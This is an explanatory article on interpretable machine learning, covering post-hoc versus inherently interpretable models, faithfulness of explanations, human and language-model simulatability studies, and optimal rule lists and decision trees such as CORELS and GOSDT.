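# Interpretable Models Whose Reasoning People Can Check

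## What does it mean for a person to be able to check a model's reasoning?

Interpretable machine learning is the study of models that people can understand well enough to check. A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as a loan application, a scan or a sentence, and returns an output, such as "refuse", "tumour" or the next word. Developers choose the function's general form, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers in it, called weights or parameters, until the outputs match a set of examples as closely as possible. How easily a person can follow the resulting model depends a great deal on the form the developers chose.

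In a neural network, the form is a web of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers arriving from other units by weights, adds up the products, and passes on a signal if the sum is large enough. Each step is easy to follow, but Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that the whole network is hard to understand because it can have hundreds of billions of connections, whose strengths were set by a training procedure. The developers can therefore state every detail of the network without being able to say what a given unit contributes to the answer. People call such a network opaque, or a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also counts a formula as a black box if its owner keeps it secret, however simple it is. Publishing a model ends the secrecy but doesn't make the model any less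 complex.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that people want even accurate models to be interpretable when a model's score on test data leaves out something they care about. One of its examples is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment and fewer of them had died. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less care. More testing on the same kind of records would not have exposed the problem, since those records contained the same pattern. A person who could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk might well have caught it.

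### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Suppose a lender's rule is to refuse applicants who missed more than two payments in the past year or whose debts exceed 40 per cent of their annual income, and to approve everyone else. An applicant with one missed payment, an income of 30,000 and debts of 13,500 has a debt ratio of 45 per cent, so the lender refuses her. She can check this by hand, work out that the lender would have approved her with debts of 12,000, and object if it recorded her income wrongly. The rule is an inherently interpretable model, meaning one whose own computation, or a stated part of it, people are meant to understand directly.

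Suppose the lender instead uses a large neural network and gives the applicant a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after the output and separately from the computation that gave it. One widely used method, LIME, alters her application many times (a little more income, a little less debt), records the network's output for each version, and fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, giving the most importance to the versions closest to the original. She then receives a chart in which debt has the longest bar. The weighted sum is easy to read, but the lender refused the loan based on the network's output, which came from a different computation.

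Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that nobody should settle for a separate explanation of a network's decisions when the stakes are high. If the explanation matched the network on every input, the lender could use it instead of the network. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong for some applicants. If it agrees with the network 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong for one applicant in ten, and an applicant cannot tell whether she is one of them.

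Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a formal version. Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes the function f. If an explanation g has K(g) smaller than K(f), the two must differ on at least one input, because identical functions have the same shortest program. This is close to a restatement of the definition, and it rules out less than it may appear to. K depends on the function and not on the size of the network, so a network with a billion weights could compute something that three lines of code would capture, in which case Rudin would advise using the three lines. The theorem also doesn't establish whether f and g differ on inputs that anyone will encounter. Rao also shows that an explanation covering a limited region of inputs can be accurate there and much simpler than one covering all inputs. Such an explanation could suit a refused applicant,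 who mostly wants to know about cases like her own.

For Rudin, matching a model's outputs is not enough to show how it reasons, because two models can reach the same answers from different facts. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race was a factor in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's model summarised the scores fairly well but misdescribed how COMPAS produced them.

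Fleisher, a philosopher, defends post-hoc methods by comparing them with idealised models in science. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, ignores the interactions between molecules, but learning it still improves a student's understanding of gases. A simple approximation to a network could likewise leave out most of the computation and still identify the features that made a difference. The comparison is good only up to a point, because physicists know when the gas law breaks down, whereas an applicant looking at a bar chart usually doesn't know when the chart misrepresents the network. Fleisher himself says that when a lender owes someone the reason for a refusal, the stated reason should be the one that drove the decision. Post-hoc methods look more useful to a developer hunting for faults. Using LIME, one group of researchers came to suspect that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies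 by the snow in the background, and a suspicion like that can be tested on new pictures. Fleisher's defence matters most where a readable model would do worse than the network, and Rudin disputes how often that happens.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

This dispute rests on a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* between faithful and plausible explanations. A faithful explanation accurately reflects what determined the model's output, while a plausible one convinces people. They consider an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful the worst combination. For example, a judge might read a risk prediction, find the accompanying reasons sensible, and wrongly take them for the model's reasons.

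People's reactions to an explanation cannot show whether it accurately describes the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights parts of a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the answers that come with the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result, even though none of the highlights accurately show which words mattered to the model.

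Jacovi and Goldberg hold inherently interpretable models to the same standard, and treat inherent interpretability as a claim that somebody has to verify. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language-processing networks that assigns a weight to each word at each step. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation of the output, until later work cast doubt on whether they reflected what the output depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no explanation that approximates a complex model will be faithful on every input, so they want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and regions of input. That seems right for approximations, but the lending rule avoids the problem because anyone who follows it is doing the model's computation, not approximating it.

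### Three things that can be transparent

Papers often call a model "transparent" without saying which part of it a person is supposed to see through. Lipton separates three possibilities.

A model as a whole is simulatable, in his strict sense, if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that produces the output. The lending rule easily meets this standard, as does a weighted sum of four features, but not one of four thousand. Rudin argues for keeping models sparse by citing an estimate from psychology that people can hold about seven items in mind, give or take two.

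Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own, even if there are too many parts to take in together. The input "debts exceed 40 per cent of income" has such a meaning. A small model can lack this property if its inputs are anonymous or heavily processed quantities that mean nothing to the reader. Lipton warns that even weights that look meaningful can badly mislead a reader who takes their signs at face value. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

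Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even on previously unseen data, but they have no comparable guarantee for modern neural networks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, sorts them by Lipton's scheme but uses the term differently, to refer to the path from input to output, which anyone can in theory inspect.

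Distinguishing the three senses casts doubt on the common belief that rules and trees are interpretable and networks are not. Lipton argues that a long rule list or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) likewise counts a network of a single unit as simulatable and excludes rule systems with too many rules. Whether a tree is too long also depends on whether we count the questions in the whole tree or only those behind one decision. A full tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions before each answer contains 1,023 questions, far more than anyone can survey, but any one applicant meets only ten of them. A person could therefore check every individual decision without understanding the tree as a whole.

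### Simulatability as something to measure

In experiments, researchers measure "simulatability" as how accurately an observer can predict a model's output on new inputs. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) defines this idea formally. Suppose f is the model, s translates an input into terms the person uses ("missed payments" in place of a coded field), t does the same for the output, and h is the person's mental picture of the model. In simplified notation, the person can predict the model if h(s(x)) = t(f(x)) for every input x. This means that translating the input and then thinking it through gives the same result as running the model and then translating its output. h and f must agree in their results, but they can reach them by quite different means. Good prediction is therefore strong evidence about what a model does but weaker evidence about how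 it does it, as the COMPAS dispute also showed.

In forward simulation, an observer sees an input and predicts what the model will output. In counterfactual simulation, an observer sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) takes this definition of counterfactual simulation from work by Hase and Bansal in 2020. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) had defined it as saying what must change in the input for the model to give a desired output. Under the later definition, the refused applicant would predict whether debts of 11,000 would bring an approval, while under the earlier one she would say how far her debts must fall to get one.

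Prediction tests are one way to evaluate interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluation methods into three types by how close they come to real use. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task with the model. Loan officers might review actual applications, for example, while the researcher counts how many errors they catch. This gives the strongest evidence and costs the most. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that members of the public can take part. Forward and counterfactual simulation are examples. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and measures a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of rules in a list or the depth of a tree.

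Stand-in measures, such as the length of a rule list, are easy to compute, and a computer can optimise them directly. But a shorter rule list is better only if studies with people have already shown that shortness helps in tasks of that kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in 2017 that much research skipped this step. Researchers declared a class of models interpretable, more or less because it looked interpretable, and then competed to find the best model within it.

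### Two routes to a check

The most complete check is to recompute the whole decision, as a person can with the lending rule. Few models are small enough for that. The other way is to read an intermediate output on which the decision depends. Suppose a neural network extracts two figures from an applicant's bank statements, one missed payment and a debt ratio of 0.45, and the lending rule uses only those figures. Nobody can recompute how the network got them, but a person can compare them with the file, correct them if they are wrong, and apply the rule by hand.

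This only works if the model actually uses the figures to make its decision. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) call a method intrinsic, their word for inherently interpretable, if its readable components are part of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. An explanation that a separate program writes afterwards doesn't meet this definition, because rewriting it completely would leave the decision unchanged.

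The criterion is necessary but does not guarantee a full check. Changing the debt ratio might change the decision even when other information reaches the decision by a separate route. Gao and colleagues count some hybrid designs with such a side channel as intrinsic. Developers add the channel to preserve performance, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation then matches the model's behaviour less fully. Leakage is a subtler failure, in which the intermediate output itself carries information to the answer that its readable meaning does not convey. If the network had learned to write 0.451 for applicants from one district and 0.450 for everyone else, and a later stage had learned to react to the difference, a person reading "45 per cent" would miss it.

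### Can people check a system more capable than they are?

If people can recompute a model's decisions, it seems the model can be no more capable than they are. Someone who could work through every move of a program that plays Go better than any human would also play better than any human, by following the same steps. Lipton makes a milder version of this objection when he warns that some arguments against black boxes would exclude any model able to match or surpass people on complex tasks.

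One answer distinguishes between simulating a model's decision in practice and simulating it in principle. A person can simulate a model in practice if they can work out its output for any input in a reasonable time, and in principle if they know the procedure well enough to carry it out with unlimited time and paper. Monte Carlo tree search, which game programs use to choose a move by playing out many possible continuations, can be simulated only in principle. A person can learn the method in about an hour, but working through a whole example on paper might take a very long time.

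Requiring only that a person could simulate a program in principle excludes nothing. Every ordinary program can run on a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, and a person can carry out a Turing machine's steps with a pencil. Even a network with billions of weights only multiplies, adds and compares numbers, so the test doesn't separate tree search from the most opaque network.

In a stricter version of the test, a person studies the model for a few hours, then has to work out its outputs for new inputs from memory, using only blank paper. Tree search still passes, but the network fails because nobody can memorise its weights. A large decision tree fails for the same reason, which is a problem for the view that trees are interpretable by nature. The test also has a loophole, because a person who knew the training procedure, the training data and the initial random numbers could rebuild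 the whole network on paper and still have no idea why it gives the answers it gives. The stricter test seems intended to measure something like compressibility, meaning whether the procedure has a description short enough to remember. But a short description helps the person doing the checking only if someone can find it.

The objection also confuses finding a rule with following it. A training procedure might find a simple rule that every expert had missed but that anyone could apply once it was written down. Such a model would outperform people and still be fully simulatable. How often such rules exist is an empirical question, and for some kinds of input they seem unlikely. The forum post *How transparency changed over time* gives images as the case where tracking a computation in one's head becomes impossible. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a person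 reading one number a second would need almost 42 hours just to read them. Where no short rule exists for inputs of that size, a person checking the decision has to rely on reading an intermediate output.

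## How do researchers test whether people can predict a model's output?

In a simulation test, an observer predicts a model's outputs once without explanations and once with them, and the researcher compares the two scores. Hase and Bansal (2020) ran such tests with students in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They describe their tests as the first to isolate the effect of explanations, because observers in earlier studies could score well in other ways, such as reading the answer off the explanation.

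### How a test runs

In one forward simulation test, a student first studies 16 examples, each showing an input, its correct label and the model's output. She then predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples. Next she studies the same 16 examples with explanations of the model's outputs, and predicts the outputs for the same new inputs again. The new inputs never come with explanations.

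In the counterfactual test, a participant sees an input, its correct label, the model's output and an altered version of the input, then predicts the model's output for the altered version. There is no separate set of examples to study. In the second round, the participant repeats the same items but also sees an explanation of the model's output for the original input. A program makes the alterations at random, changing one to three fields of a table row or swapping a few words of a sentence for similar ones.

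Write a₀ for the observer's accuracy without explanations and a₁ for her accuracy with them, both as fractions of 1. Then:

simulatability gain = a₁ − a₀

normalised gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

If a student predicts 70 per cent of the outputs correctly without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the gain is 0.09. She originally got 30 per cent wrong, so the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3, meaning that her errors fell by 30 per cent. This is a net figure, so she may have corrected 15 predictions in every hundred and got 6 wrong that she had previously got right.

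Normalising helps when tests differ in difficulty, since a student who starts at 95 per cent can gain at most 5 percentage points. But it also magnifies noise near the top of the scale. From a baseline of 95 per cent, two more correct answers in a hundred give a normalised gain of 0.4, and two fewer give −0.4. Researchers who report a normalised gain should therefore report the baseline too. Hase and Bansal report the plain difference.

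### What the controls prevent

*A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes forward simulation as a task in which an observer looks at an input and its explanation and works out the model's output. Hase and Bansal point out that many explanation methods make this trivial. A LIME explanation, for example, can include the output of LIME's own weighted sum, which is usually close to the model's output, so the observer can copy it. Three earlier studies had tested people on the same items the explanations covered. Testing people on items that weren't explained prevents copying, because they have to apply what they learned to new cases.

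People also learn about a model by seeing examples of its outputs. If students score 75 per cent after studying explained examples, researchers can't tell from that score whether the explanations or the examples taught them. The first round of predictions provides a baseline, because by then the students have seen the same examples without explanations. Hase and Bansal conclude that any improvement in the second round must come from the explanations. That is slightly too strong for the forward test, since the students have also studied the examples twice and no group restudied them without explanations. The extra practice probably mattered little, though, because average accuracy in that test fell slightly with three of the five methods.

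A student could also score well by ignoring the model and answering the question herself. The two networks in the study were right about 81 and 83 per cent of the time, so on a random sample of inputs, someone who always gave the correct label would match their outputs equally often without knowing anything about them. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, which reduces this strategy's score to 50 per cent. In the counterfactual test, they ensured that half of the alterations changed the model's output.

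They also made students answer every item. Some explanations apply to very few inputs. One example is the rule that the model calls a film review positive if it contains the word "bittersweet". If students could skip every review without that word, the rule would look excellent, even though it is useless for almost all reviews.

### What Hase and Bansal found

One of the networks labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Hase and Bansal compared five ways of explaining such predictions:

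- LIME shows five of the input's features with their weights in its weighted sum.
- Anchor finds a rule that makes the model's output very likely to stay the same for similar inputs.
- The decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits that ends by flipping the output.
- The prototype method is a model in its own right, which classifies an input by its closest learned reference case and shows that case.
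- The composite method combines the other four.

The researchers recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten took a second test with new data and a new method. After exclusions, the study had 2,166 responses from 39 tests. The table shows the gain for each method in points, with the 95 per cent confidence interval as a ± figure. Two columns split the responses by kind of data, and two others split the same responses by kind of test.

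| Method | Census records | Film reviews | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average baseline | 70.7% | 62.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +1.68 ± 10.07 | +3.68 ± 9.67 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision boundary | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −1.93 ± 13.25 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
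| Composite | +0.33 ± 10.30 | +3.80 ± 11.09 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only two of the twenty intervals exclude zero. LIME raised accuracy on census records by 11.25 points (interval about 2 to 20), a normalised gain of about 0.38. Prototypes raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.53 points (interval about 1 to 18). Even these two results could be due to chance, since twenty comparisons at the usual 5 per cent level would produce about one apparent success on average if no method had any effect. Their p-values are 0.014 and 0.032, and a standard correction for comparing five methods would require a p-value below 0.01. The intervals are also too wide to rule out gains of 5 or 10 points from several of the other methods.

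The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". Their ratings did not predict how useful the explanations were. On film reviews, Hase and Bansal estimate that the chance of a correct prediction was between 2.9 points lower and 5.2 points higher with an explanation rated 5 than with one rated 4. The range for census records was almost the same. A modest link is still possible, but the composite explanations show the risk of relying on ratings. On census records, they received the second-highest average rating, 5.1, but raised accuracy by a third of a point.

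One failed item shows what the explanations lacked. The model had labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The program changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the model switched to negative. After seeing explanations, only 7 of 13 students predicted the switch. Anchor had given the word "bittersweet" as enough for a positive label, but that doesn't show what happens when the word is removed. LIME had given small weights to all three changed words, which suggested that the label would stay the same. No reviewer would write the altered sentence, either. Hase and Bansal kept such items because the model still has to label them, but a person might reasonably care less about predicting them.

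Memory may also have held the students back. Some said that during the forward test they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples. This could explain why prototypes seemed to help only in the counterfactual test, where the explanation stayed beside the input.

### Training a program to take the test

Hase and Bansal's 39 sessions left most intervals close to 20 points wide. A study large enough to narrow them, or to cover many more methods, would be expensive. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose a cheaper first step called SimEvals. For each explanation method, they train a separate small neural network, the agent, on the information a study participant would see, and measure how often it answers correctly on new items. They suggest that researchers then test only the promising methods on people.

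On the census data, agents trained on 1,000 items predicted the model's output 88.7 per cent of the time without explanations, 93.7 per cent with Anchor and 100 per cent with LIME. The students in Hase and Bansal's study scored in the same order, at 70.7, 75.8 and 81.9 per cent. But the agents' test was easier, because each agent saw the explanation of the item it had to predict. The students never did in either the forward or the counterfactual tests, which their figures combine. The matching order is therefore weaker support for SimEvals than it first appears.

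Tests with the agents also show how much an explanation can reveal about the model's output. According to an appendix to *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, the LIME explanations included LIME's own prediction for the item. When the agent received only the weights, its accuracy fell from 100 to 96.3 per cent. SHAP divides the model's output among the input's features, so an agent only has to learn to add SHAP's figures to get the output. With SHAP, the agent reached 99.3 per cent.

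A person can also work out every answer from the lending rule, but the same rule applies to all applicants, including those the lender has not yet assessed. SHAP has to run the network to produce new figures for each applicant, so someone who can add up those figures has not learned to predict the network's output.

Chen and colleagues also compared agents with people on a different task. They gave 80 online workers the height, length and predicted price of a piece of furniture, and asked whether the model would predict a higher price if the piece were longer. The workers were right 69.4 per cent of the time with LIME explanations and 48.6 per cent without explanations. The agents were right 99.7 per cent of the time with LIME and 60.3 per cent without. Only some workers learned to use LIME's weights for this. An agent's score can show that an explanation contains the answer, but people may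 still fail to find it.

### Language models as observers

An agent of this kind starts out knowing nothing and receives explanations as lists of numbers, whereas a language model can read instructions and explanations in ordinary words, as a person would. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used language models as observers to compare concept-based explanations. Their main experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, covered 24,560 combinations of data, classifier, explanation and prompt, and cost about seven dollars.

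Poché and colleagues tested text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's occupation from a short biography. Such a classifier turns each text into a long list of numbers before choosing a class. The researchers looked for recurring patterns in those numbers and treated each pattern as a concept. They described each concept by the words that activated it most strongly and calculated how much it counted towards each class. The observer read the task description and the important concepts for each class, studied example texts with the classifier's outputs, and then predicted its outputs for new texts. For comparison, some prompts left out the examples or the concepts. No prompt included explanations of the new texts.

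Poché and colleagues ranked methods of finding concepts by comparing every pair under matching conditions and counting the wins. Non-negative matrix factorisation came first. Sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers so that only a few patterns are active at once, tied for second with another technique. Two older methods, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, did worse than giving the observer no explanation. Two of Google's Gemini models gave similar rankings. The researchers acknowledge that they have no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

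Poché and colleagues also ran the tests with the class names hidden, so that "Surgeon" became "Class_0". The explanations clearly helped only then. With the real names visible, the researchers found no difference between prompts with and without explanations, and they suspected that GPT-4o-mini was not using the concepts and was classifying the texts itself.

### When the observer solves the task itself

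Poché also led a replication, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), so it is not an independent check, although it is more critical of the method than the original paper. The replication used six datasets and four language models as observers: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each score used 100 predictions, whereas the original design allowed 20 for each random draw of examples. The team also added two kinds of explanation, LIME's word weights and short justifications written by another language model.

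Sparse autoencoders and similar methods again did better than no explanation, and the two older methods came near the bottom. This ranking is based on wins, though, and the average differences in score were small. With class names visible, sparse autoencoders beat each rival method in 60 to 66 per cent of comparisons, by an average of less than 2 points. For three of the observers, average scores were around 64 to 68 per cent, and concept explanations generally added only one to three points. LIME gave a statistically reliable improvement only for Qwen, and the written justifications gave none. Llama scored lower with every kind of explanation than with no explanation.

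The replication's proposed explanation is that observers mostly solve the classification task themselves and make little use of what they read about the classifier. On one set of film reviews, observers that knew only the class names gave the correct label more than 90 per cent of the time. They matched the classifier on only about half of the reviews, as perfectly correct labels would, because the classifier was wrong on half of the test items.

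On several other datasets, observers with no examples and no explanations matched the classifier more than 70 per cent of the time. Always giving the correct label would again have scored 50 per cent. To reach 70, an observer has to match at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors, even if it matches all the correct outputs. Presumably the same texts mislead both models. So even when the items are balanced by correctness, as Hase and Bansal's were, an observer can score well above 50 per cent without learning about the model. Hase and Bansal's students averaged 69.7 per cent in forward tests before seeing any explanation, so they too must have matched about two-fifths of the networks' errors, though they had examples to learn from.

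The content of the explanations also seemed to matter surprisingly little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, explanations from sparse autoencoders described the dentist class with words like "teeth" and "Dentistry", while those from singular value decomposition gave only words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against it. The average score was 71.2 per cent with either method. Telling the observers to reproduce the classifier's output, even where they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most clearly with distinguishing similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, which the observers could not easily do themselves.

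The explanations may have contained little that the observers could not already guess, so these results do not prove that the observers ignored them. The observers were models with at most 15 billion parameters that answered without reasoning first, so more capable models might behave differently.

### Hidden names and a baseline that gives them away

Researchers hid the class names to make observers use the explanations. An observer that sees only "Class_0" and "Class_1" can't answer until it works out what the labels mean, but an explanation can reveal that without describing how the classifier decides. The replication tested this with a deliberately empty explanation that gave each class's own name as its only concept. The observer reads that the concept "surgeon" supports Class_0, translates the label and classifies the biographies as it did when the names were visible.

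When the class names were hidden, this baseline scored higher than every real explanation method. It beat sparse autoencoders by an average of 2.2 points and no explanation by 13.8. When the names were visible, it beat no explanation by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Replacing the class names in the explanations would not solve the problem, because a word like "teeth" reveals the dentist class almost as well. The baseline's high score undermines the main positive result of *ConSim*, where explanations had clearly helped only when the names were hidden. Some of that improvement may have come from real information about the classifiers, but we can't tell how much from the scores.

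The replication recommends including a baseline like this in any test with hidden names, so that a method gets credit only for what it adds. It also recommends tasks that are too new or too hard for observers to solve from prior knowledge. Researchers should use several observers, prefer the more capable ones, and report each observer's results separately. They should repeat the test with enough random draws to get stable scores, and report the size of each difference as well as its statistical significance.

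It also recommends including more items that the classifier gets wrong, because those reveal most about the model. This needs care when there are only two classes. If the classifier is wrong on 80 per cent of the items, an observer that notices this from the examples can score 80 per cent by solving the task and giving the opposite answer.

### What a high score shows about the model's process

Hase and Bansal write that a person's ability to predict a model's outputs indicates that they understand why it produces them. The trained agents are a counterexample, because one of them, itself an opaque network, matched the census model's outputs on 88.7 per cent of new records without any explanations.

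An improvement in predictions when explanations are provided is better evidence than accurate predictions alone, because something in the explanations must have helped. In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues found that methods with higher simulation scores also tended to do better on separate measures of faithfulness. But the baseline with class names shows that an explanation can raise scores a great deal without describing the model's process.

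The choice of test inputs also affects the result. Suppose a lender's network relies on applicants' postcodes, and applicants from the postcodes it refuses also tend to have high debts. People who read an explanation that wrongly attributes refusals to debt would do well in a forward test on ordinary applications. They would fail a counterfactual test that lowered an applicant's debts but kept her postcode, because they would expect the network to approve her and it would still refuse. Random alterations like Hase and Bansal's would include that case only by chance, so a researcher who suspects the postcode has to make the change deliberately.

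A low score is also hard to interpret. An explanation could describe the model's process exactly but be too long to remember, and students in the forward test had to predict from memory. Memory matters less when a model is small enough to work through on paper, because a person can look at the whole model while predicting.

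## How do rule lists, decision trees and point scores reach a decision a person can recompute?

Rule lists, decision trees and point scores can fit on a page, so a person can work out the output by following the model itself.

### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, with a default at the end. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule whose condition is true, and that rule gives the prediction. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, published the following list, which predicts whether a defendant will face a new criminal charge within two years:

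1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

For a 22-year-old woman with three prior offences, rule 1 doesn't apply but rule 2 does, so the list predicts a new charge. With only one prior offence, she would reach the default, which predicts no new charge. The list also predicts a new charge for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no prior offences. A defence lawyer who objected to that could point to the rule that produces the prediction.

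All three rules above predict yes, so reordering them would change nothing, but in other lists the order matters. Angelino and colleagues give one that predicts whether New York police will find a weapon on someone they stop and search. If the officer stopped the person because of a suspicious object, the prediction is yes. Otherwise, it is no for people stopped outdoors and yes for everyone else. Someone stopped outdoors because of a suspicious object gets a yes, but would get a no if the first two rules were swapped. The rule about being outdoors therefore means "outdoors, and not because of a suspicious object". In a list of thirty rules, the last one applies only to people who met none of the other twenty-nine conditions, which is a lot to keep in mind.

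### How a computer finds the best list

Angelino and colleagues found these lists with CORELS, a program that looks for the best list it can build from a given stock of conditions. The best list is the one with the lowest value of

R = ℓ + λK

where ℓ is the fraction of training cases that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules before the default, and λ is a penalty that the developer chooses. If λ is 0.01, each extra rule costs as much as getting 1 per cent of the cases wrong, so a rule has to correct at least 1 per cent of them to earn its place. The researchers trained each list on about 6,217 records from Broward County, Florida, which makes 1 per cent about 62 people. In their main comparison they set λ at 0.005, or about 31 people.

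The stock held about 122 conditions, each using one or two facts about a defendant. These can form 122 × 121 × 120, or about 1.8 million, ordered lists of three rules, and more than 210 million lists of four. CORELS avoids checking every list by using branch-and-bound search, which extends partial lists one rule at a time and discards any that provably cannot lead to the best list.

Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best complete list so far has three rules and gets 33 per cent of cases wrong, so R = 0.33 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.36. CORELS then evaluates a partial list whose two rules already misclassify 35 per cent of all cases. Those errors plus the penalty for two rules come to 0.35 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.37. Later rules can't reduce this figure, because the first rule that applies to a case determines its prediction. CORELS can therefore discard every list that begins with those two rules.

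Other shortcuts narrow the search further. Two partial lists with the same conditions in a different order cover the same people, so CORELS keeps only the more accurate order. If two defendants have identical records but different outcomes, every list will be wrong about one of them, so CORELS can count that error from the start.

CORELS generally found the best list within seconds and needed up to about ten minutes to prove that it was the best. The proof covers the training data and the conditions that the developers supplied. Different age bands, or conditions that combine three facts, might give a better list, and another list could do better on new people. When the researchers ran CORELS ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the records each time, about seven runs gave three rules much like those above, with an upper age limit of 22 instead of 23. The others added a rule for people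 aged 23 to 25. The lists were about as accurate on the omitted records as COMPAS, the proprietary tool that ProPublica said was racially biased.

Both COMPAS and the lists wrongly predicted a new charge more often for black defendants than for white ones. The lists don't use race, so a reader can see that the difference in their errors must come through age, sex and prior offences. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, against 2.6 for white defendants. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this may also explain COMPAS's errors, but that remains a guess. They also say that it's unclear whether their own lists are fair, and that the lists describe correlations and shouldn't guide policy on what prevents crime.

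### Decision trees

In a decision tree, the answer to each question determines which question comes next. The first question in a tree for the same task might be whether the defendant is under 24. If so, the next question is whether they have at least two prior offences. If not, it is whether they have more than three. Each path ends at a leaf, which holds a prediction. For the 22-year-old with three prior offences, both answers are yes, and the leaf predicts a new charge. For a 40-year-old with the same record, both answers are no, and the leaf predicts no new charge.

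Any rule list can be rewritten as a decision tree, and any tree as a rule list, but one form may be much shorter. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) cites a 1987 result by Ronald Rivest on this. For example, a list whose conditions each combine up to three facts can express everything a tree three questions deep can, and more.

Most software builds trees greedily. CART and C4.5, two widely used programs, try every available question on the full dataset, keep the one that best separates the outcomes, and repeat the process within each branch. C4.5 measures separation by entropy. If a fraction p of the cases in a group have the outcome "yes", the group's entropy is

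H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when all the outcomes in a group are the same and highest when they are evenly split. The program picks the question that gives the lowest average entropy across the resulting groups, weighted by group size. It never goes back to change an earlier question.

Choosing questions greedily can go badly wrong when two facts matter only in combination. Suppose the patients who recover are those who took exactly one of two drugs, and equal numbers took neither drug, only the first, only the second, and both. After a first question about either drug, each branch contains equal numbers of patients who recovered and patients who didn't, so the question appears useless. A greedy program may stop there or choose an irrelevant question that looks slightly better. A tree with questions about both drugs would classify every patient correctly.

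GOSDT, a program published in 2020, instead searches for the tree with the lowest total of training error and a penalty for each leaf. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra leaf must correct at least 1 per cent of the training cases to be worth adding. GOSDT also uses the penalty to decide when to stop splitting a group. If making a group into a single leaf would misclassify 0.8 per cent of all training cases, that leaf would add 0.008 + 0.01 = 0.018 to the total. Any split would create at least two leaves, whose penalties alone would add 0.02, so GOSDT can leave the group whole. For larger groups, it keeps track of the lowest and highest possible totals for each question. Once the lowest total for starting with age is above the highest total for starting with prior offences, GOSDT can rule out age as the first question without examining the trees below it.

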